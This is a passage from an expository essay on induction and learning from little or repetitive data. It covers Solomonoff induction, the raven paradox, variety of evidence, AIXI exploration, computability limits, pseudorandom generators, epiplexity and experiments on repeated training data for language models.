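T₀ = 2π√(L/g),

where L is the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity. By this formula, the width of the swing makes no difference. Newton's laws without the small-swing approximation give

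T = T₀ × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …),

where θ is the largest angle from the vertical, in radians.

Suppose a learner starts with even odds between the two laws, knows T₀ exactly, and times each swing with an independent random error of 1%. If the exact law is true, each swing gives on average ½ × (difference/error)² nats of evidence for it. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

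| Largest angle | Difference between the laws | Evidence per swing | Swings needed for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.0019% | 0.0000018 nats | 3.8 million |
| 5° | 0.048% | 0.0011 nats | 6,100 |
| 20° | 0.77% | 0.29 nats | 24 |
| 60° | 7.3% | 27 nats | 1 |

For small angles, the evidence grows with the fourth power of the angle, so doubling the width of the swing provides as much evidence as sixteen times as many repetitions. With a one-metre pendulum, which takes about two seconds per swing, a single 60° swing provides several times as much evidence as nearly three months of 1° swings.

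Suppose the learner begins by favouring the textbook formula by 1,000 to 1. It will predict narrow swings almost perfectly. The first 60° swing will then add nearly all of the 6.9 nats of loss that the bound allows, after which the learner will favour the exact law by roughly 400 million to 1.

If the learner does not know T₀ and has to work out the string's length from the same timings, no number of 60° swings will separate the laws, because the textbook formula fits them just as well with a string 15% longer. The learner needs swings of two different widths. One narrow swing and one wide one give odds of hundreds of thousands to 1 for the correct law, even if the length is unknown. A clock that runs 1% fast doesn't affect this comparison, because it changes both timings by the same factor. The same clock would ruin the three-month experiment, which depends on detecting a difference of 0.0019%.

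### When a black raven counts against "all ravens are black"

*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that Solomonoff induction does not obey a principle proposed by the philosopher Jean Nicod, that seeing an F that is a G should raise our belief that all Fs are Gs. So even though every narrow swing fits the textbook formula, we cannot assume that each one adds a little support for it.

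Their simplest example uses a universal machine whose prior puts nearly all its weight on three streams of observations:

- non-black things that are not ravens, forever (weight 1/2)
- black ravens, forever (weight 1/4)
- one black raven, then non-black ravens forever (weight just under 1/4)

All ravens are black in the first two streams, so the learner's belief in that claim starts at about 75%. Seeing a black raven then rules out the first stream and leaves the other two about equally likely, so the belief falls to about 50%.

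An observation lowers belief in a claim when the hypotheses it rules out made the claim more probable than the remaining hypotheses do. Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen on any universal machine. For example, after a long, orderly stream of green apples, belief that all ravens are black has climbed close to 100%, because a single program explains everything so far and never outputs a raven. An unexpected black raven refutes that program. A fair share of the remaining programs output a non-black raven later, so belief drops.

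They also find that on any computable stream without non-black ravens, the original M lowers its belief that all ravens are black at infinitely many steps, even though that belief tends to 100% in the long run. This happens because some programs print the data so far and then stop. Such a program never prints a non-black raven, so its weight counts in favour of the claim until the next observation eliminates it. Rescaling M removes these programs, and belief then falls only finitely many times, so the infinitely many falls are a side effect of M's missing probability. The drop after the green apples is more important because it still occurs after rescaling. For streams that involve chance, the proofs do not establish whether belief rises or falls, which can depend on the machine and the particular observations.

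The philosopher Carl Hempel noticed an awkward consequence of Nicod's criterion. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple is an instance of the second statement, so by Nicod's criterion it should confirm the first. Many Bayesians accept that the apple confirms the first statement, but only very slightly.

Leike and Hutter instead blame Nicod's criterion, and repeat an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A random draw is about ten times more likely to produce a black raven in the second world, so drawing one is good evidence that a white raven exists. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) goes further and argues that, with suitable background knowledge,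 one can refute any rule of induction, not just Nicod's. Like the black raven, a narrow swing fits the textbook formula, but it supports the formula only if some rival gave that swing a lower probability.

### Does varied evidence confirm more?

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis is that, other things being equal, a more diverse set of evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly (Claveau and Grenier, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*). Keynes, Carnap and Hempel all discussed the idea, and it has wide support among scientists.

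Bayesians have explained it in two main ways. One concerns correlation. If a hypothesis H implies two results E₁ and E₂, then

P(H | E₁ and E₂) = P(H) / (P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁)).

The less we expected the second result after seeing the first, the more it supports the hypothesis H. Suppose H starts at 10% and the first result, E₁, had a probability of 50%. If the second result, E₂, comes from repeating the same test and we gave it a probability of 95% after seeing E₁, belief in H rises to 21%. If E₂ comes from a different kind of test and we gave it 55%, belief rises to 36%.

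The other explanation, due to Paul Horwich, is that diverse evidence rules out more rivals of H. Evidence is diverse in his sense when those rivals give it a low probability. Timing wide swings after narrow ones provides such evidence, because the textbook formula makes the wide-swing timings very improbable.

*Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence* (1996) objects that the correlation account leaves out the hypothesis under test, which determines what sort of diversity is relevant. For example, painting the pendulum a new colour before every swing would make the observations more varied without helping to choose between the two laws. *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* (2022) shows that, under two recent Bayesian definitions, redescribing the same two bodies of evidence can reverse their ranking.

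The best-known counterexamples come from Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r and then always reports correctly. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. Two positive reports come in, either from one instrument or from two independent ones. Common sense prefers two instruments, but Bovens and Hartmann find that one instrument confirms the hypothesis more whenever

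(1 − a) × (1 − r) > 1/2.

This happens when we have little trust in the instrument and a randomizer would seldom give a positive report. Two positive reports in a row are then a good sign that the instrument is not a randomizer, and this gain in trust outweighs the loss of independence.

Claveau argued in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) that unreliable instruments are better modelled as stuck than as random. A stuck instrument gives the same report every time, so a second reading from it adds nothing. The following table compares the models for r = 0.2 and a = 0.1, where a is also the chance that an unreliable instrument is stuck on "positive". The table assumes the instruments test the hypothesis directly.

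| Where the two positive reports come from | Likelihood ratio for the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Two independent instruments | 12.25 |
| One instrument, random if unreliable | 26 |
| One instrument, stuck if unreliable | 3.5 |

With stuck instruments, two independent sources always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than one. Claveau then found that the variety of evidence thesis could still fail for partly independent sources, where a little more independence sometimes weakened the confirmation. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and that these failures disappear under a simpler measure. Landes does not think this vindicates the thesis, because the failures in Bovens and Hartmann's model remain.

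The exceptions also occur with sources that are probably reliable. In an example from Claveau and Grenier, the source is reliable with probability 75%, and it checks consequences that occur 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true but only 1% of the time if it is false. A first positive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. Repeating the same test leaves it at 79%. But if the same source gives a positive report about a different consequence, belief falls to 67%, because two such rare events are unlikely and a source that always reports "positive" becomes the better explanation. The probability that the source is of this kind rises from 8% to 39% after the first report, and to 67% after the report about the different consequence.

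In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider sources that are only somewhat biased, such as drug trials paid for by the manufacturer. They find that repeating a trial with the same source confirms more than using a new source if a positive report from a biased source would be stronger evidence than one from an unbiased source, no matter how likely we thought the bias was. Suppose an unbiased trial detects a real effect 95% of the time and reports a false one 20% of the time. A positive report from a biased trial that always detects a real effect would then be stronger evidence only if that trial's false-positive rate were below 21%. Since biased trials in their model also have more false positives than unbiased ones, repeating the trial with the same source confirms more in this case only if the biased rate is between 20% and 21%.

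Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions, which seems right. But the exceptions all arise from doubts about the source, and repetition helps only because it can provide evidence about the source's reliability. None of them lets a learner separate two laws by repeating an observation that is equally probable under both.

### Choosing what to observe

A learner that can widen the pendulum's swing doesn't have to wait for an informative observation. Solomonoff induction can't do this because it is passive. Its predictions have no effect on the data, just as predicting the movements of the planets doesn't change them. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) describes this as the method's main theoretical limitation. Hutter's agent AIXI also chooses actions. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent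 has a higher expected total reward under the same universal prior, but another agent may do better in any particular environment.

One reason is that AIXI may choose not to find out. Suppose an agent has a familiar action that always pays 0.5, and an untried one that pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent values a reward one step later at 90% of its present value, so a steady income of 0.5 is worth 5 in total and an income of 1 is worth 10. If p is the probability that the untried action is the good one, a single trial is worthwhile when

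10p + 4.5(1 − p) > 5,

which means p must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that starts with p at 5% will never try it. The familiar action pays 0.5 in either case, so its results have a likelihood ratio of 1, and p stays at 5% forever. A more patient agent that discounts by 1% a step would try the action if p were above about 1%, but some threshold always remains.

An agent can also stop exploring after a bad experience. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives an example with the same 90% discount, in which one unrewarded trial at step 100 leaves the agent expecting less reward from exploring further than from not exploring.

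Hutter once conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, for AIXI and for every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), AIXI does learn the true value of its own policy. Its beliefs about other policies may stay wrong, because it stops exploring once it rates its policy as good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

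The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than maximizing expected reward would justify. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* constructs an agent like AIXI that keeps exploring forever, but less and less often, and whose average performance approaches the optimum in every deterministic computable environment. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp achieves a similar result in environments that involve chance, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Neither result limits how long the agent takes to approach the optimum, so they are of little use to an agent with a limited number of observations. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* also proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in this sense.

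An agent can instead choose the action that it expects to reduce its uncertainty between hypotheses the most. If it considers the two pendulum laws equally likely, it expects to gain less than a millionth of a bit from a 1° swing and almost a full bit from a 60° swing, so it would choose the wide swing at once. It would also ignore the noise from a camera with its lens cap on, which is unpredictable but carries no evidence about the room.

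Unlike widening a pendulum's swing, some experiments are dangerous. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* proves that in environments where an agent can be destroyed or incapacitated, any agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal eventually will be. AIXI can avoid this because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, but it then has no guarantee of discovering that a better policy exists.

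## What is lost when the ideal has to be computed

Even after a perfect experiment, a reasoner still has to work out what the evidence implies. Solomonoff induction puts no limit on the computation this takes, and runs every program for as long as necessary before making a prediction. A bounded reasoner, which has finite computing time and memory, can't do this, so it loses some of the ideal's guarantees.

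### Why no program can compute M

To find M(x), we would need to know every program that prints a string beginning with x. We can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to a running total whenever it prints x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But at any moment many programs are still running without having printed all of x. Some of them eventually will, but Turing proved that no program can always tell which. So we can't calculate how far the total still has to rise.

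Predictions are harder still, because each one is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the programs found so far give x a weight of 0.008 and x1 a weight of 0.006, so the estimated probability that 1 comes next is 75%. If we then discover programs with a combined weight of 0.004 that print x followed by a 0, the weight of x rises to 0.012 and the probability drops to 50%. Later discoveries may raise it again. The estimates eventually settle on the right value, but we can't know when.

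Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate these predictions from below, although a program can approximate M(x) itself that way. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that finds a number of ones after which the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, prints that many ones, prints a 0, and repeats. The search always succeeds, because the predictor eventually learns any stream that continues with ones forever. The resulting stream is computable, yet the predictor favours the wrong bit at every 0, infinitely many times, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

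### Putnam's diagonal argument

A computable method can't match M's guarantee either, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 in a critique of Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam wanted a method of prediction that a program could carry out and that would eventually pick up any computable pattern, but no method can meet both requirements. The proof uses the construction from the discussion of the convergence theorem, in which each new bit is whichever one the predictor gives the lower probability, or a 0 if there is a tie. The predictor fails at every step, yet the stream is computable, because the program that generates it is just the predictor plus a few instructions.

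For a predictor that always gives each bit a probability of 1/2, this "diagonal" stream is all zeros. For Laplace's rule it is 010101…, which also has an obvious pattern. We could improve the predictor to recognise alternating bits, but the improved version would have its own diagonal stream.

If the predictor is a 10,000-bit program, its diagonal stream has a complexity of at most about 10,000 bits. M would therefore guess at most about 10,000 bits of the stream wrong, while the predictor might guess every bit wrong. So a computable predictor that can learn every stream of complexity up to n bits must itself be nearly n bits long.

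Sterkenburg adds that allowing incomputable methods doesn't solve the problem. If methods can use an oracle for the halting problem, the same argument produces a stream on which they fail, and the same happens at every higher level of incomputability.

Ordinary data are unlikely to contain a diagonal stream, because each bit of the stream depends on a fresh run of the predictor. An opponent with a copy of the predictor could easily produce one, though, using only slightly more computing power than the predictor does.

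### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't combine two of their replies to critics, because computable approximations of M need not converge with one another. The first reply, to the common complaint that M depends on the universal machine, is that different machines' predictions converge. Critics also commonly object that nobody can compute M, and defenders answer that programs can approximate it, for example by giving up the search for short programs after a fixed time.

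The standard convergence theorem requires two priors to give probability zero to the same events. A computable approximation gives probability zero to its own diagonal stream, because each bit cuts the probability of the stream so far by at least half. A different approximation may give that stream a positive probability, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

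For example, suppose one learner always treats a stream of bits as fair coin tosses, and another starts with equal weights on "fair coin" and "zeros forever". After ten zeros, the second learner gives "zeros forever" a probability of 99.9% and predicts that the next hundred bits will all be zeros. The first learner gives those hundred zeros a probability of about 1 in 10^30, and no number of further zeros will change its predictions.

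Sterkenburg points out that any computable method, including the first learner, counts as an approximation to M. For any such method, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation so that the machine runs only that method within the limit. So the fact that a method approximates M is no evidence that it predicts well.

Defenders could insist on approximations that agree about what is impossible. Neth replies that every computable prior rules out some computable stream, so the approved approximations would all have to rule out the same streams in advance, which is the kind of assumption M was supposed to make unnecessary. Defenders could also say that a reasoner can adopt M's probabilities and use approximations only to calculate them, much as an engineer can use 3.14 without believing that it equals π. Neth doubts that a physical system can adopt a prior it can't compute, because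 such a system seems able to represent and act on only computable priors.

For a learner with little data, the dilemma changes less than it appears to. Long-run convergence never determined which early predictions to trust. Part of the error guarantee also still holds. A computable mixture that gives a hypothesis weight w loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that hypothesis on any data. But the learner can no longer be sure that the true source is among its hypotheses.

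### The gold standard

Solomonoff gives M a more modest role when he describes it as a gold standard. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, which studies norms of rationality that real thinkers might approach but could never satisfy. We can approximate M by running every program up to a certain length for a certain number of steps, and the approximation converges to M as both limits increase without end. Progress in machine learning might even consist of making such approximations closer as computers become more powerful.

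Sterkenburg isn't persuaded, because the theory doesn't specify which universal machine to use or which approximations will predict better in the short term, and a practitioner needs to know both. Anyone who wants a prediction must also decide when to stop calculating. If a program can make that decision, the whole method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. According to Sterkenburg, the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. It would be more helpful to examine what a learning method assumes and when those assumptions suit the data.

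This criticism seems right about M as a guide to designing methods. M is more useful as a limit on what computation can achieve. If M would need another thousand observations to settle a question, a faster computer won't remove that need, although background knowledge might. But even if M would need only a few observations, every feasible method may still do no better than chance.

### Short programs that nobody can find

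Cryptography provides the clearest example. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. It is secure if no polynomial-time test (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no polynomial-time method can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance.

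*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting programs that make random choices to illustrate how demanding this definition is. These programs must run almost as fast with pseudorandom numbers as with truly random ones, because otherwise their running time could be used to tell the two apart.

Suppose a generator's code takes 5,000 bits and its seed 256 bits. A program of about 5,256 bits then prints the entire stream, so M mispredicts at most about 5,256 bits. Over a billion bits, a feasible learner mispredicts about 500 million. Finding the seed by trying every possibility would mean searching 2^256 seeds, or about 10^77. A computer that tested a billion billion seeds a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

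The data contain plenty of evidence for the right program. Each new bit doubles its odds against a fair coin. Because of the program's length, those odds start at about 1 to 2^5,256, so after 5,356 bits they are about 2^100 to 1 in its favour. A learner that already had the generator's code would need only a few hundred bits of output to determine the seed, if it could do the computation.

No learner, however intelligent, can learn about a room from a camera with its lens cap on, because the noise it records contains no information about the room. The output of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator would look just as random to a learner with realistic computing power, even though it contains enough information to predict everything that follows.

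This example is also stronger than Putnam's in one respect, because a secure generator with a random seed defeats all feasible predictors at once, while Putnam's argument needs a different stream for each predictor.

The example assumes that one-way functions exist, which is unproved. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for nearly all inputs, and secure generators exist only if they do. Multiplying two large primes may be one, since recovering the primes from their product appears to be far harder than multiplying them. A particular generator may also turn out to be weak even if others are secure. The example doesn't imply that the laws of nature are as hard to find as a secret seed. But if the assumption holds, it does prove that a short description and abundant data are not enough to make a pattern learnable in practice.

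### Levin search

When we can check an answer, there is a systematic way to look for it. Leonid Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time, with each extra bit of length halving a program's share. It stops when a program produces an answer that passes the check, such as an exact copy of the data. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the limit on its running time as

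search time ≤ 2^L × T,

where L is the length in bits of the best program for the task and T is the time that program takes by itself. The factor 2^L doesn't depend on the particular problem, but it can be astronomically large. If the best program takes one second and is 20 bits long, the search takes at most 12 days. At 40 bits the limit is about 35,000 years, and at 100 bits it is about 4 × 10^22 years.

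Experience can shorten the search by making useful programs shorter to describe, for example when a new solution reuses parts of an old one. If past data shorten the description from 100 bits to 20, the limit on search time falls from 4 × 10^22 years to 12 days. Achille and Soatto prove that the base-2 logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information shared by the data and the solution, which in this example is 80 bits, or about as much as ten characters of text can hold.

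A small amount of relevant data can save an enormous amount of computing time. But if a 30-bit program describes the source of the tasks, past data can save at most about 30 bits, or a factor of about a billion in computing time.

With unlimited time, a solver that can check its answers doesn't need past data, since it can try every possible answer. But nobody can check a prediction before the event, so even an ideal predictor has to learn from observations.

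### Speed priors

M ignores how long programs take to run. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative, the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. It builds on a measure of Levin's in which a program costs

length in bits + log₂(running time).

Doubling the running time therefore increases the penalty by as much as adding one bit to the program. The penalty is about 120 bits for a 100-bit program that takes a million steps, and the same for a 110-bit program that takes a thousand.

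*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proved the first general error bounds for speed priors. In its version, a program's weight is 2^(−length) divided by its running time. If some program generates a deterministic stream in polynomial time, the number of wrong guesses grows at most logarithmically with the stream's length. For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits. After a billion bits, its running time has reduced its weight as much as about 60 extra bits of length would, so the predictor has guessed at most about 1,060 bits wrong, compared with 1,000 for M. When the source involves chance, the extra loss over n bits is at most proportional to √(n log n).

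The errors increase only slightly, but the computing time is still enormous. Filan and colleagues show how to compute their prior in doubly exponential time and Schmidhuber's in exponential time. They also use a version of Putnam's argument to prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time. If a good approximation ran in polynomial time, so would a program that used it to generate a stream in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted. The approximation would get every bit of that stream wrong, but the error bound allows only logarithmically many mistakes.

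Schmidhuber's version runs in polynomial time on streams that a polynomial-time program generates. But the calculation behind this result includes a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the length of the generating program in bits. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60.

Speed priors don't make pseudorandom streams feasible to predict. They penalise programs that take a long time to run, but a pseudorandom generator runs quickly once someone has the seed, and finding the seed takes a long time.

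### Epiplexity: what a bounded reasoner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a way to measure information that takes the learner's computing time into account. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

program length + expected log loss on the data.

The length of this program is the data's *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure a reasoner can extract within the time limit. The expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what the reasoner still can't predict.

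The following table applies these measures to three sources of a million bits, assuming that the generator is secure against any reasoner within the time limit.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros only | 0 | 0 | very small |
| Fair coin | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | very small |
| Secure generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 | about 1,000,000 | very small |

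The generator scores close to the string of zeros on Shannon entropy, but about the same as the coin on the other two measures. Finzi and colleagues prove that this holds for any secure generator and polynomial-time reasoner, up to a constant and a negligible error.

They also tested language models on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The three states have eight combinations, so eight bits specify a rule. The models were given random rows of 64 cells and had to predict the result of applying a rule 48 times.

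- With rule 15, the models soon predicted the result almost perfectly, and there was little to learn.
- With rule 30, they made no progress, and the results looked random to them.
- With rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

The three rules have equally short descriptions and take the same computation to run, so program length gives no hint of these differences.

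The order of the data can matter too. An ideal reasoner gets the same total information from learning x and then y as from learning y and then x, up to a small constant. Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 to a starting row for eight steps, then trained models to predict the result from the starting row or the starting row from the result. The models predicted the result as well as possible, but they never did as well at recovering the starting row. In another experiment, models saw chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. With enough computing power, putting the position first made the games harder to predict but taught the models more structure.

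These measures also qualify the rule that processing data can't create information, because that rule assumes unlimited computation. The chess program AlphaZero learned to play better than any human without seeing any human games. Everything it learned followed from the rules of chess and a short training program, but a bounded reasoner has to do the computation to learn it. A bounded reasoner with few observations can likewise keep learning by working out what they imply. But this work can't help it choose between two theories that give the observations the same probability.

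Epiplexity is hard to measure. Searching all programs is infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. Their quick estimate adds up how far a network's loss during training exceeds its final loss. A stricter method, in which one network learns from another, usually gives a figure several times smaller, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. Even when epiplexity is high, the structure it measures may be irrelevant to the question someone wants to answer.

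### Two decoding contests

Two informal contests tested whether people could find the short program behind a file. In one, held in 2022, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, received a file of about 134,000 bits with no explanation of its format. They had two weeks to describe the process that generated it, and they succeeded in two days. Yudkowsky's story about decoding an alien message inspired the contest.

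Every eighth byte of the file had one of only four values, and one reader recognised the file as 2,095 numbers in the standard 64-bit format that computers use for decimals. Some numbers were half of an earlier one, and others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. Another reader used these clues to work out the rule. The list starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The program takes the next two unused numbers, x and y, and appends xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the list. If x or y is larger than 2 in absolute value, it appends x/2 instead and uses up only x.

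The reader's program had fewer than 20 short lines and reproduced the file exactly. A standard zip program had reduced the file only to 59% of its original size.

The puzzle was solvable because readers could confirm one part of the answer at a time. Suppose a program has four parts with 1,000 possibilities each. Checking each part separately takes at most 4,000 guesses, but checking only the finished program may take a trillion. A secure generator gives no partial clues, and the organiser said that using one would have made the contest nearly impossible.

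Some readers objected that the encoding was too easy. Before the contest, one of them had argued that people couldn't decode an arbitrary binary file, but had explicitly excluded trivial encodings. The organiser agreed that the contest was a little too easy and regretted using a standard number format. The file also contained every number the process had generated, whereas real measurements capture only a small part of a larger system. Still, the organiser thought the alien story had led many people to dismiss the correct format, and counted the result as evidence in favour of intelligence.

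*Challenge* then posed a much harder puzzle. Its generator was about as long as the solution to the first puzzle and used only integer arithmetic, logic, loops and arrays, but it took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The author wrote "I'd be shocked if anyone solved this one" and meant the puzzle partly to show how hard people find it to infer even fairly simple programs. Nobody had posted a solution in the discussion by May 2024, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere.

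The two puzzles are about equally easy for Solomonoff induction because their programs are about equally long, but the running time makes a large difference for people. At ten minutes per attempt, one laptop could test only about 2,000 complete guesses in two weeks, or 200,000 with the hundredfold speed-up that the author expected from a faster programming language. If the results of most of the computation never appeared in the file, readers would also have had fewer partial clues. But the lack of a solution is only weak evidence of how hard the second puzzle was, since one commenter suspected that many people had spent their effort and interest on the first.

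## What trained AI systems learn from little or repetitive data

The people who decoded the LessWrong file had years of experience, and nobody could say how much it helped. Researchers can, however, control what an AI system learns from. Most of the experiments below use neural networks, programs with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step so that the network predicts its data better.

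### What a second pass is worth

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers used to train on most text only once, but they are running short of new text and increasingly repeat what they have. Although an ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from an exact copy, trained networks learn a good deal from one because a single pass leaves much of the text's information unused.

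The standard early result comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe how the benefit fades, they fitted a law in which E passes through U different tokens are worth

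U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))]

fresh tokens. The constant R sets how slowly repeats lose their value, and for ordinary language models it came out at about 15. Each pass is then worth about 6% less than the one before, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times the original text. The table also includes R = 500, a value that a later study found for a different kind of model.

| Passes | Worth in fresh passes, R = 15 | Worth in fresh passes, R = 500 |
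|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 38.5 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 90.8 |
| No limit | 16 | 501 |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the 2023 findings as showing that repeating data does negligible harm up to about four passes, gives useful gains up to about 16, and gives none after 40.

Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that the law cannot account for harm from repetition. A network trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise its accidental details and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass through the same text.

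Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeats directly. Suppose a model makes four passes through a billion tokens and ends up as good as one that read 2.5 billion different tokens once. The three billion repeated tokens did the work of 1.5 billion fresh ones, so each was worth half a fresh token. In their main experiments, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of all the repeats fell to one half after about

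2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes. That is four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter.

Larger models overfit sooner on a fixed amount of text. With a billion unique tokens of training text, the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of passes for web text stayed near 4.

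The order of the repeats also mattered. Chai and Xiong compared going through the whole text several times with repeating each chunk several times before moving to the next. Repeating chunk by chunk raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, while shuffling the chunks within each pass changed it by less than 0.01. Both methods used the same text, so the increase comes from the training method. This could matter for video, where consecutive frames are nearly identical.

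These experiments used small models without the usual safeguards against overfitting, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the largest systems.

### Near-duplicates and stronger models

Exact copies are easy to remove from a collection of text, but deciding whether an article and its translation count as one document or two is harder. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that the answer depends on the model.

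Researchers took 1,000 documents and altered them without changing their meaning, for example by translating them into Chinese, French or German. For each version, they calculated how training on it would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the change depended mostly on surface features such as the language. In more capable models, a document and its translation changed the parameters in similar directions, so training on the translation was more like training on the original again.

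Kazdan and colleagues turn this into an effective sample size. If n documents express K different meanings equally often, and ρ is the share of the training signal that two versions of the same meaning have in common, then

effective sample size ≈ n / (1 + ρ(n−1)/K).

This is the earlier formula for observations that all share an error, with ρ/K as the correlation between two documents. If ten million documents express a million meanings, they count as about 5 million independent documents for a weak model with ρ = 0.1, but only 1.7 million for a stronger one with ρ = 0.5.

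The stronger model may learn so little from the translation because it has already learned the content from the original, so it isn't necessarily worse off. But it will run out of new things to learn sooner, and a huge text collection may contain less for it to learn than the token count suggests. Kazdan and colleagues also compared 192 million web documents and found that documents with very similar meanings were much more common in very large collections than expected from smaller samples.

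They could not train models at the scale where translations start to act as duplicates, so they trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on exact repeats, which they describe as a worst case. Limiting the number of different documents hardly affected the smallest models but increasingly held back the larger ones.

### Getting more from the same text

Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to extract more from a fixed amount of text by using more computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) started with 200 million tokens and a standard training recipe. More passes over the data and more parameters helped at first, but a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

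Two changes removed this limit. The first was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling the parameters towards zero throughout training. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The second change was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size, but much of the gain came at modest sizes. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

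qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion.

Another approach is to use diffusion language models, which learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, so each pass through a text gives them a different task. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 of these models and 100 ordinary (autoregressive) ones. For the diffusion models, up to 100 passes were almost as good as fresh text, and the constant R in the law above was about 500. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model made 500 passes and the best ordinary one made 50. The diffusion models needed far more computation, and ordinary models were better when computation was limited.

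Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the benefit to the many different orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict tokens. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of it to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that ordinary models can do as well with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random hiding to ordinary models and estimated that it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

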